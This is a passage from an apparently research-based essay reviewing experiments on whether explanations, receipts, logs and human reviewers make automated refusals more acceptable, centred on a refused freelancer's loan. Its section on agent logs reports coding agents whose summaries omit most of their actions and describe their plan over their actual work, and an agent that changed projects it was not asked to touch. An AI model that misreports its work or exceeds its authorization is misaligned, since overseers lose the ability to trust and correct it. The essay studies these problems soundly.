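The German effects were probably larger than the British ones because of what the explanation added. Bad outcomes can't account for the difference, since everyone in both studies read about an unfavourable decision. The German study compared giving readers the fact that decided the case, often in one sentence, with giving them no explanation. A bank whose letter already states the main ground should expect a much smaller gain from rewriting it.

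### A blocked purchase

Unlike readers of a vignette, customers of a company don't know whether the reason they are given is the real one, and they have lost something. For *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) worked with a firm whose algorithm blocked purchases when it classified the buyer's account as holding too little money. Members of the team describe the experiment in an INSEAD Knowledge article, *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*.

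The sample was 16,399 blocked purchases, averaging about $164 each. In its usual message, the company attributed the block to "customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added a sentence to explain that the company blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers". They call this a teleological explanation, one that gives the algorithm's purpose but not how it works.

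Customers who read the extra sentence were 7.4 per cent less likely to contact customer support, and the firm closed their inquiries almost two hours sooner on average. They completed their purchases about as often as those who received the usual message. These results reflect behaviour with real money involved. The comparison was also demanding, because the usual message already contained a reason of sorts, which MSI's *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, a marketing institute's summary of the research, describes as a placebic explanation.

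Still, the effect was small. Every customer who got the usual message contacted support, so a fall of 7.4 per cent means that about 93 in 100 of those who got the longer message still did. A contact rate of exactly 100 per cent is also strange, and without knowing the reason for it, it is hard to say what effect the longer message would have at a firm with fewer complaints.

The sentence may not have been candid, either. The firm let its most trusted customers go ahead without enough money because it assumed they would top up their accounts. That makes less sense for an algorithm designed for customers' financial well-being than for one designed to protect the firm from unpaid bills. Customers couldn't check the claim, and some apparently found it good enough.

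The team's online experiments tested whether people value an explanation only when they can use it. Participants took a test of visual perception and failed. Some then learned where they had gone wrong, which the researchers call a mechanistic explanation. Others learned only the purpose of the test's algorithm, and a third group got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who knew their mistake were more likely to do so and were more satisfied than the other two groups. When they couldn't, the two explanations were equally satisfying, and both were more satisfying than no explanation.

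This supports the instrumental view more directly than anything in the German study, because people valued a usable reason more when they could use it. But the instrumental view doesn't explain why people without a second chance preferred some reason to none, since neither kind of reason could get them anything. They seem to have wanted assurance that the refusal had a legitimate purpose, as the informational view predicts.

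Less reassuringly, when participants had to answer extra questions without pay, even being told openly that they were being exploited satisfied them more than being given no reason. Bobocel and Farrell found the opposite with an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy, so perhaps people tolerate a bad reason mainly when little is at stake. In the 2020 version of the paper, Tomaino and colleagues also report that people accepted a stated purpose as fair even when the algorithm's means were unfair.

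In the final experiment, people were as satisfied when told only the purpose as when also told how the algorithm chose people. They were less satisfied when told the purpose and that the choice came from a black box nobody could explain. By this measure, a bank that can't explain its own model would do better to describe its good intentions without mentioning that it can't explain the model. The researchers acknowledge that their findings might give less forthcoming firms a way to avoid transparency.

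### Confidence in spotting a wrong refusal

An explanation is supposed to help people notice when a decision is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this with 8,860 adults for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders. Participants imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions. For each one, they saw the applicant's details, the result and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for every correct answer.

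Two of the decisions were correct, one an approval and the other a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm used a record of a debt collection that didn't appear in the applicant's details.
- It relied on a single past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants got one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used the data. Another showed which factors the algorithm used and how important each was. A third also gave averages and sources for those factors, and the fullest added the exact rule.

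| Percentage of participants who | List of all data | Factors used | Factors with averages and sources | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a decision correctly, on average | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62 | 74 | 75 | 78 |
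| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt better informed and more able to object, but were worse at recognizing when to object. About three quarters of those who saw the exact rule felt confident, yet fewer than a third challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts. The exception was the false record of a debt collection, which more than nine in ten people in every group noticed. Explanations of the factors helped slightly in that case.

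The people who saw only the list of data accepted the correct refusal as often as the other groups did. This suggests that they weren't simply more suspicious, but one case is only limited evidence. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it and distracts them from asking whether the rule is sensible. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, but something similar happened in Lee and colleagues' study, where participants hesitated to depart from an allocation once they had seen the algorithm's scores.

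The experiment has three limitations. Every group got some explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations leave people worse off than a bare refusal would. The researchers used their own simplified model of who misses payments to decide which refusals were wrong. Participants could challenge a decision with one click, whereas a real appeal takes effort, so real applicants might challenge less often, whatever explanation they read.

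The freelancer's refusal is most like the one in which the algorithm failed to consider relevant facts. If her bank tells her its rule about twelve-month income, she can check the figure, find it correct and conclude that the refusal was sound, without being reminded that the bank never asked about her operation. She might notice this if the bank gave her a list of everything it knew about her, because the operation wouldn't be on it.

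### Feeling informed and feeling in control

Most of these experiments can't show whether explanations give people a sense of control, because of what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Main things measured | Closest measure to control |
|---|---|---|
| Henning and Langenbach | Fairness of the decision and of the treatment, and how comprehensible the decision was | None |
| Binns and colleagues | Agreement, understanding, suitable factors, fair process, deserved outcome | None, after they dropped a question about voice |
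| Schoeffer and colleagues | Informational fairness and trustworthiness | None among the main measures |
| Tomaino and colleagues | Contacts with customer support, satisfaction, fairness | Whether people used a second chance |
| Belton and colleagues | Correct judgements, comprehension, opinions of the explanation | Confidence in challenging a wrong decision |

Henning and Langenbach use a question about appropriate treatment to measure procedural fairness, but it could just as well measure courtesy. Answers to it correlated so strongly with answers about the decision itself (0.88) that readers may have been giving one overall judgment. No question covered whether the refugee, the mother or the student had a say.

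Binns and colleagues tried out Colquitt's question about whether people had been able to express their views, but dropped it after participants struggled to interpret it, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the question seemed to apply only to dealings with a human. Without it, Binns and colleagues could learn whether people thought the process was fair, but not whether an explanation made them feel heard. The readers of Kim's loan refusal later answered a version of the question without apparent trouble.

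One interview participant complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation". Others liked counterfactual explanations because they offered the applicant a way forward, such as asking for a smaller loan. But some concluded that the applicant deserved the result because he could have acted differently. Believing that an applicant had control can therefore lead people to blame him and accept the refusal, even if nobody told him beforehand which of his choices would count.

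Schoeffer and colleagues make the clearest case for a link between information and control. They conjecture that some information may enhance "assumed process control" and so make the procedure seem fairer and the system more trustworthy. This is plausible, because an applicant who learns that income over twelve months matters knows when to apply next and may feel that she could have managed the last application better. But higher trust can't confirm the conjecture, because information could raise trust without any feeling of control, as the informational view holds. Researchers would have to measure assumed process control itself.

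Belton and colleagues measured confidence, which is the closest thing to a sense of control in these experiments, though it concerns the power to object afterwards, not influence over what the algorithm considered. Explaining how the algorithm worked raised this confidence by four to six percentage points compared with a plain list of data. People had little reason for the extra confidence, since the explanations also made them worse at recognizing wrong refusals. This happened even though the explanations were accurate, whereas sceptics usually worry about institutions that deceive people.

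The link between information and control was better founded when people could act on what they learned. Participants who learned where they had gone wrong in the perception test were readier to try again, and the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study felt more in control after learning about an algorithm that did respond to them. The German letters and the message about blocked purchases show that people mind a refusal less when they think they know why it happened, but feeling informed is different from feeling in control. The freelancer could feel fully informed after reading a good letter from her bank and still answer, correctly, that she had no say in the decision.

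## Whether a record of the process changes acceptance

Even a receipt that gives no reason might make a refusal easier to accept, because it commits the bank to one account of what it did. But there seems to be no published experiment in which people got a receipt, log or signed record of an automated decision about them and then rated their control, the fairness of the decision or their willingness to accept it. Gupta proposed a decision receipt but did not test it with human participants.

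The evidence therefore comes from people in other situations. Some had an AI agent working for them and could see what it had done. Others looked at records that a tax authority or an internet company kept about them. Unlike the freelancer, none of them had just lost something they wanted.

### Reading an agent's log

People who delegate work to agents often say they want a record. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9 per cent of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, but it changed others too. A log would have listed those changes, but only after the agent had made them. The study also found that people can trust an agent without seeing everything it does if other safeguards reassure them, so they may accept its work without a log even if they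 want one.

Users usually read the agent's own summary, which is a poor substitute for a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in 5,851 sessions with coding agents. The agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its actions, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The summaries left out just as much when the session later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

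*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing logs directly. It reports three small studies, with twelve participants each, of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants could read this log as they worked with the agent, but they still missed errors. Ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

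The third study compared the ordinary log with a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Result | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
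| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Each person judged four answers with each log, so the difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. Confidence rose most when people were accepting a wrong answer. With so few participants this is tentative, but it fits the results of Belton and colleagues' much larger experiment on credit decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarizing an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

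These logs resemble receipts because people read them after an automated system had finished to decide whether to accept the result. But participants in the third study only imagined having asked for the work, and they could redo it themselves in the browser, whereas the freelancer can't run the bank's system again. Both groups also had a log, so the study doesn't show what difference having one makes, and nobody asked participants how fair the process was or how much control they felt.

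Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, did ask about control. Sixteen people each did one task with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarized them, and another with PISTA, an agent that pauses after each important step to explain it, show the formula, and let the user correct it or try an alternative. People felt more in control with PISTA, and twelve of the sixteen felt more ownership of the result. They completed about the same share of the task requirements with both agents (53 per cent with PISTA and 50 per cent with the other).

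PISTA added several features at once, so the study can't show which produced the sense of control. The most likely cause is the power to change each step, since fifteen of the sixteen participants used the feature to try alternatives. That power is decision control, which the freelancer's receipt doesn't give her. But the study supports the argument that the same information is more useful to delegators while they can still act on it. It also suggests a risk, since one participant said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary.

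A log can also make people less willing to accept what an agent did. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students trying out an agent that can send emails and run commands, examines whether users are dissatisfied because the output contains errors or because the agent exceeded what they had authorized. Some cases of an agent exceeding its authorization are visible only in a record. For example, the practitioner whose agent changed other projects could have been happy with the one they had asked for.

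### Receipts from the tax office

Governments have tested receipts on a far larger scale. In 2011 the White House published an online taxpayer receipt showing people what their taxes had paid for. Since 2014, the British tax authority, HMRC, has given income taxpayers an annual summary of how it calculated their tax and how the government spent the money. Democracy Journal's *Will They Ever Stop Hating Taxes?* cites the economist Alice Rivlin's argument that people accept taxes more readily if they know exactly what the money is for. The informational view makes a similar prediction about receipts in general.

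The American evidence gives this idea little support. In a survey experiment by the political scientist John Sides, published by YouGov (2011), respondents who saw their tax receipt had nearly the same opinions about spending cuts and higher taxes as those who did not. Two advocates of the receipt had anticipated this, comparing it to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. An applicant who already distrusts her bank might likewise see her distrust confirmed in its receipt.

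*Information and Preferences Over Redistributive Policy* (Barnes, Feller and colleagues, 2014) describes a field experiment planned around the mailing of the summaries in Britain. The researchers couldn't withhold the summary from anyone, so they randomly chose half of a national panel, encouraged them to look out for it, and gave them extra incentives to study the details. They then asked everyone on the panel how much the government spent in four areas.

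In Good Authority's *What do your taxes pay for?*, the researchers report that the encouraged group averaged 1.2 correct answers and the other group 1.1. They found no sign that anyone's politics had moved left or right, although politicians on both sides had expected the receipts to help them.

The gap of 0.1 measures the effect of the encouragement, which is smaller than the effect of reading the receipt. Some people in the encouraged group probably ignored it, and some in the other group probably read it anyway. Suppose that the encouragement led an extra three in ten people to read it, and made no difference in any other way. Reading it would then have added

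0.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.33 correct answers.

Even that would be a modest gain in knowledge, and the experiment gives no reason to expect it to change attitudes.

People seem to have learned the least from the summary's calculation of their own tax, which is the part most like a loan receipt. HMRC's *Qualitative research to understand recall engagement and use of the ATS* found that those who remembered getting the summary knew more about how the government spent their tax, but not about how HMRC had calculated it or how much they had paid.

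A receipt can also lower support, depending on how its author groups the figures. Under the British categories, someone earning £30,000 would read that she had contributed £1,663 to welfare. Stanley and Hartman (2017), in *Tax preferences, fiscal transparency and the meaning of welfare*, conclude from a survey experiment that such summaries may damage support for state spending if they make redistribution seem unfair to people. A bank makes a similar choice when it writes reason codes. "Income below minimum" and "recent recovery in income not considered" could both be accurate for the freelancer, but she would probably find the first easier to accept.

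Like the freelancer's receipt, a tax summary is official and personal, arrives after the event, and gives the recipient no way to change what it records. But readers don't learn from a tax summary that they have lost something, and few have any reason to dispute it. The experiments also measured political opinions, which people form over many years, so a receipt might well affect a refused applicant's view of one bank more than the summaries affected those opinions.

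### Looking at one's own data

A record of personal data is closer to a loan receipt, because it can include data that an automated system uses to draw conclusions about someone. Google's My Activity page shows users the data the company has stored about their searches and other online behaviour. *Are privacy dashboards good for end users?* examined how people reacted to their own page. The amount and detail of the data surprised them, but they were less worried after seeing it. According to *Transparent Data Collection Increases Trust Among Users*, an article from the German research centre CASA, 40 per cent were less concerned about Google's data collection than before, while 15 per cent were more concerned.

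These users had some real control, since they could change what Google stored. But only 25 per cent said they would change a setting or their behaviour, so most of the reassurance can't have come from using that control. It may have come from knowing they had it, or from seeing that the company was willing to show them the data. Florian Farke, one of the researchers, remarks that Google clearly benefits from offering the page, and sceptics would add that the company gained this goodwill without having to collect less data.

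The page may also have reassured people because it listed their activity but not what Google inferred from it. Farke explains that if someone searches for toys, Google may infer that she has children and a partner. A list of such inferences might reassure people less than a list of searches. A follow-up paper, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2024), describes the earlier fall in concern as contrary to expectations and examines what happens when people see their activities connected to the inferences. The same issue would arise with a loan receipt. The freelancer might not mind seeing her income on it, but she would surely mind a line that rated her as likely to default.

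Unlike a receipt, My Activity doesn't record a decision, so people who find nothing alarming in their data can stop worrying. A rejected loan applicant still has no loan, even if she finds nothing alarming in her receipt.

### Records that few people read

Many people will never look at a record, particularly if they have to fetch it. British employees whose tax comes out of their wages get an annual tax summary by post, while people who file their own returns have to find theirs in an online account. HMRC's *Quantitative research to understand recall engagement and use of the ATS* reports that only a small proportion of those who file their own returns open it each year. Posting the summary doesn't guarantee much use either. HMRC found in interviews that people seldom used it again and often filed or recycled it, though some of the most engaged checked that they had paid the right amount.

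Refused applicants have a stronger motive to read their receipts than taxpayers do. Still, receipts that a bank puts behind a login are unlikely to affect acceptance much, because applicants who don't open them can't get a sense of control from them.

It can still protect people if somebody else checks a sample. Suppose a bank issues 10,000 receipts, and one in a hundred cites a rule that the bank had already withdrawn. An applicant who checks only her own has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. If a consumer group checks 300 receipts chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one is

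1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The argument for voting machines that print a paper ballot is similar. If even a small share of voters read their ballots carefully and report mistakes, a machine that alters many votes is likely to be caught. But a voter who complains can't easily prove that she pressed the right button, so officials may blame her for the mistake. A signed receipt is better evidence, and the freelancer can take it home and show it to an expert, whereas a voter has to check her ballot before she casts it.

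Checking a sample is unlikely to catch rare errors. If one receipt in 10,000 were wrong, the consumer group's 300 checks would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. If they missed it, whoever held that receipt would have to notice the error herself. The method also requires applicants to hand over their receipts or a regulator to collect them. If every receipt omits the same relevant fact, the checkers will miss the omission unless they think to look for it.

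People may also leave the checking to another AI system, which could be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported claims in the agents' reports. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these claims, so they were probably harder than average. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and a consumer group would be wise to compare a model's verdicts with a person's before relying on the model to audit receipts.

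None of this shows whether independent checks make refusals more acceptable. Applicants would at least have to know about the checks and trust whoever carried them out. On the instrumental view, the checks would matter to the freelancer only if they might lead the bank to reconsider her case.

### Losing trust by disclosing AI

A receipt normally names the system that made the decision, so an applicant may first learn from it that AI was involved. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (*Social Psychology Quarterly*, 2026), Schilke and Reimann find that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. They had already reported such a loss of trust in 2025, and in the newer paper they try to explain it.

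Their explanation is that disclosure makes the person's conduct seem less legitimate. People first see her way of working as less typical, then see her as less committed to the job, and finally doubt that the work reflects her own judgement. A vignette experiment and a replication supported this sequence. In one of their examples, a human resources manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may feel she has avoided a judgement they expected her to make herself.

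A loan officer who signs a refusal and then sends a receipt showing that software made the decision would be in much the same position. The comparison is weaker for a bank that has always described its lending as automated, because it has no undisclosed use of AI to reveal and few people expect personal commitment from a scoring system. The research is also about trust in a person, and applicants may judge an institution by different standards.

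Schilke and Reimann point out that this loss of trust could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI, since those who conceal it avoid the loss. If the same is true of lenders, a bank that voluntarily issues honest receipts might look worse than a competitor that issues none. A law requiring all lenders to issue them would remove that disadvantage.

Explaining the decision might make up for some of the loss. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared two forms of transparency in government decisions, explaining an algorithm and making it accessible. Explaining it had the larger effect on trust and also somewhat increased trust in the human decision-maker, though the results varied by type of decision. A signed receipt with a digest of the lending rules gives applicants something like access without an explanation, which would probably reassure the freelancer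 less than an explanation would.

Trust isn't always a benefit, either. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied people making hiring decisions with advice from an AI whose reasoning appeared on the screen word by word. Seeing the reasoning made participants trust the AI more but rely less on what only they knew. If loan officers react the same way, a detailed record of the system's reasoning might lead them to give less weight to what they know about an applicant, such as the freelancer's operation.

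### An experiment with receipts, explanations and hearings

Existing studies often test several safeguards at once. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026) describes a registered online experiment in Italy about a voucher programme with automated checks. One group reads about the risks of algorithmic inequality, and another reads about the same risks together with explanations, a right of appeal and an independent audit. If the second group is more favourable, the result won't show which safeguard made the difference.

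*Is everything under control?*, a Belgian experiment on government data exchange, came closer. One group read about the control citizens would have over their data, another chose, in an exercise, which types of data the government could share, and a third did both. The third group had relatively high trust and support, but also relatively high concern about the policy. People who already distrusted government were more positive when they got both the information and the exercise. Perhaps being told about control means more to them if they can also try it out. But the experiment had no comparison group without either the information or the exercise, and the choices in the exercise had no real consequences.

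A better test would involve applicants for something they need, such as a grant of 1,000 euros for freelancers who have lost income. An automated system would make the first decision, and everyone it refused could appeal to a person with the power to reverse it and a duty to consider new evidence. The researchers would vary three things independently, which makes eight groups:

- Hearing: half of the applicants can describe their circumstances before the decision, and the system takes what they say into account.
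- Explanation: half get a true account of why the system refused them.
- Receipt: half get a signed record of the data the system used, the version of the rules and the time of the decision, with a plain-language copy.

The receipt should leave out the reason for the refusal, as Farley's format allows. If it included the reason, the researchers couldn't tell whether the receipt or the explanation had an effect. They would also have to deliver all the letters equally quickly, since people may react to a delay.

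The applicants would rate their voice and their influence separately, and say whether they meant influence over the first decision or over what could happen next. The researchers would record who opened the receipt, who appealed and who applied again. Independent reviewers would assess every refusal, including those nobody appealed, to find out which were wrong.

| Finding | View it would favour |
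|---|---|
| The receipt helps wrongly refused people win appeals, and those who can't use it don't value it | Instrumental |
| The hearing raises fairness ratings even among people who expected no influence from it | Relational |
| The receipt raises fairness ratings but not ratings of influence, and adds less when people also get an explanation | Informational |
| The receipt raises ratings of influence over the first decision, and wrongly refused people appeal less | Sceptical |

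More than one of these findings could turn up. The last would be the most worrying, because that influence would be imaginary.

If the hearing works, some applicants who would otherwise have been refused will get the grant, so those still refused will have weaker cases on average than those refused without a hearing. This would slightly bias a comparison of the two groups' acceptance. The researchers could reduce the problem by asking about voice before announcing the results, and by reporting how many decisions the hearings changed.

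The experiment would also need many participants. Suppose the receipt raises acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, the researchers would need about 780 refused applicants, half of them with receipts. Testing whether the receipt's effect differs by 0.2 standard deviations between people with and without an explanation would take four times as many, about 3,100. A small charity couldn't recruit that many, but a large lender or a public benefits agency probably could.

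## Whether a human decider or reviewer changes acceptance

Some opponents of machine judges argue that "having your day in court" means having another human decide your claim. Chen and colleagues started from this argument in their 2022 hearing experiments. If it is right, people who get an explanation and a hearing from a machine still lack what they want most. The relational view's prediction depends on who can confer standing. If only a person can, a human decider should make a refusal seem fairer even when she decides exactly as the machine would have, but her presence should matter less if standing comes from the institution.

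People might also want a human decider or reviewer for reasons that have little to do with respect. A human may be able to correct a mistake or change her mind, which would give the person affected some chance to influence the decision. People may also expect a human to be right more often than an automated system.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about three public decisions: police predicting which parts of a city will have violent crime, a school predicting which applicants will graduate, and an immigration officer predicting where a refugee is likely to find work. Each participant read about the same procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

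| Procedure | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human decides with an algorithm's help and always makes her own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

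On average, participants rated the algorithm with high human involvement fairest and the algorithm alone least fair. Both ratings differed significantly from those of every other procedure. Ratings of the human alone and the human who usually relied on the algorithm did not differ significantly.

Participants rated a careful human 0.31 points fairer when she had an algorithm than when she decided alone, which suggests that they did not simply want a person in charge. They also thought this combination was the most accurate, rating it 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.90 for the human alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach estimate that this belief explains a considerable part of the combination's advantage in fairness.

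Perceived accuracy doesn't explain why participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. They thought the algorithm was about as accurate (4.83, versus 4.90 for the human), and adjusting for these beliefs left the fairness gap almost unchanged. In the 2022 hearing experiments, by contrast, beliefs about accuracy seemed to explain part of the gap. Participants in those experiments read about a man who had lost his case, and a bad result may make people wonder whether the decision was wrong.

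The differences are also modest. The best and worst procedures are 0.56 points apart, and even the worst scored above the midpoint. The refusal letters in Henning and Langenbach's German experiment mostly scored below the midpoint, probably because those readers knew the decision had gone against someone.

High human involvement is expensive because the institution has to pay for both the algorithm and all the human work it might have replaced. A human who usually relies on the algorithm costs much less, and participants rated that procedure about as fair as an entirely human one.

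### A brief look from a judge

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found an even easier way to close the gap in courts. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority.

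The third procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, report much the same result from a smaller experiment, in which 264 people viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together similarly to those made by a human alone.

These results differ in one respect from the public-sector experiment, where participants did care how much work the officer put in. They rated an officer who always made her own analysis 0.36 points higher than one who usually didn't. But an officer who usually relies on the algorithm makes no analysis of her own in most cases, whereas a judge who conducts a brief review at least looks at the case. People may care more about whether someone looked at the case than about how long she spent on it.

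People may also think a quick look is enough to catch a glaring error. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies were satisfied with being able to make very small corrections to an algorithm's forecasts, and a brief review may reassure people for the same reason. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on how many errors such reviews catch, which fairness ratings don't measure.

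Adding a human reviewer fully closed the fairness gap between human and robot courts among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an abstract for a talk on an earlier version of the paper, adds that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Two guesses could explain these results. People who think courts treat Black defendants badly have less reason to prefer a human judge, which would make the gap smaller. They may also doubt that a judge who glances at a biased recommendation will notice the bias, which would keep a reviewer from fully closing the gap.

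### Human-washing

If a brief review satisfies people as well as a thorough one, institutions have little reason to pay for the thorough one. Chen and colleagues warn that the result may be "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a badly flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

Suppose the freelancer's bank has one employee review 300 automated loan refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. If 30 of the refusals are wrong and she catches three, 27 applicants are still wrongly refused loans. Yet if people react as they did to the courts, they would consider this procedure about as fair as one in which an employee decided every case.

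The participants knew how thorough the review was, and it made little difference to their judgement. Sceptics usually worry that institutions will hide how little a safeguard does, but a bank might disclose that its employee spends 90 seconds on each case without losing much goodwill. Rules that only require disclosure would therefore do little about cursory reviews. A regulator would have to examine the reviews themselves, for instance by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to the employee's cases and counting how many she reverses.

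The opposite worry, that judges merely repeat what an algorithm recommends, has limited support. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal justice and finds that the scores have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Many judges evidently still decide much as they did before. These findings are weak evidence about a bank employee with a daily quota, who has less independence and less time.

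A human who departs from the algorithm does not necessarily improve the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Green and Chen on pretrial bail, in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped White ones. Black defendants would be better off if such reviewers did not use their power to override the algorithm.

### Why an employee's checks did nothing for Kim

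Yurrita and colleagues found no detectable effect of human oversight on procedural fairness in the case of Kim's refused loan, where an employee checks the bank's system. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes a null result of this kind to suggest that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough. The finding seems to contradict the court experiments, but the human role there is different, since the judge considers a recommendation rather than checking a system.

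In the court experiments, the human had final authority over the case. Kim's bank had an employee check only the system's low-confidence decisions. If the system refused Kim with high confidence, no one reviewed the decision. The bank's process is closest to the one in the public-sector experiment where an officer usually relied on the algorithm. Her involvement raised ratings by only 0.20 points compared with the algorithm alone.

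Kim's experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume a standard deviation of 1.55 for their ratings, which makes 0.20 points about 0.13 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual threshold, with one rating from each person, researchers would need roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.13² ≈ 930 people in each group.

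Yurrita and colleagues had 267 participants in total and used a stricter threshold. Their seven-item score is probably less noisy than a single rating, which would reduce the number of participants needed, but hardly to about 130.

The score may also hide an effect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked one general question about whether the procedure was fair, whereas Kim's readers answered seven narrower ones. An employee's involvement could make a procedure seem more ethical, as a human reviewer did for the appeal in Kim's study, but less consistent, and the two changes would cancel out in the average score.

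The setting may matter too. People are used to a judge deciding in person and regard a court as acting in their name, while few expect somebody at a bank to think hard about each application. On the relational view, a human should therefore increase acceptance less at a bank than in a court. No experiment has compared the same reviewer in both settings, so this is the least certain of the possible explanations.

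Much of the policy debate takes the value of human review for granted. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examines submissions about how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. The submissions stress human review, which can be defended as upholding human dignity, but only a few mention that reviewers can be biased, slow and expensive. The paper also asks whether the reviewer could rely on the information the algorithm used. That question matters more to the freelancer than the dignity of the review, because the information leaves out her operation.

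### Whether people miss respect when a machine decides

A fairness rating doesn't show whether people felt respected, so studies that asked about treatment separately are useful. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, people rated AI judges significantly lower on both procedural fairness and interactional fairness, which concerns how the decider treats people. Adding a human made up for both shortfalls.

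At work, the effect of a human decider depends on whether the decision is favourable. In a survey experiment, 446 North American workers imagined that a manager or an algorithm had decided about their hiring, training, workload, promotion or dismissal. When the decision went their way, they felt that the manager treated them with more respect than the algorithm did. When it went against them, the difference was not significant. A favourable decision from the algorithm felt more respectful than an unfavourable one from the manager.

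This is hard to reconcile with the version of the relational view in which only a person can show respect, since that view is supposed to explain why people accept bad news. Perhaps being refused by someone who knows you hurts, and this cancels the benefit of their attention. However, the workers still trusted the algorithm less after bad news, and felt more that it treated them as objects. Some objected to the question because they thought a program could be neither respectful nor disrespectful.

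Tyler, who helped develop the relational view, has considered whether online platforms need human deciders for content moderation, the work of finding and penalizing posts that break their rules. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler reviewed studies of whether fair enforcement leads users to follow the rules voluntarily. Tyler had earlier explored this idea, as an alternative to relying on punishment, in research on people who broke Twitter's rules (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*).

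The review acknowledges that voice, explanation and respectful treatment appear to conflict with the use of algorithms, but concludes that the conflict is not inherent. Platforms can build the conditions for procedural justice into automated moderation, it argues, if they understand what users like and dislike about algorithms. Tyler therefore seems to favour the institutional reading of his own theory, at least for platforms.

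This is a literature review, so it can show that the two are compatible but not how much is lost when no human takes part. Losing a post is also usually less serious than losing a loan. Larger platforms in the EU must already involve people in handling complaints, so the practical question there is whether a human should also be involved before users complain.

### When people prefer the machine

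A human decider can be a disadvantage if people expect the decider to be prejudiced. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, people rated an officer who decided alone and an algorithm that nobody could override almost equally fair, at 4.51 and 4.50. Humans' overall fairness advantage over algorithms came entirely from the other two scenarios. The researchers suggest that people had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

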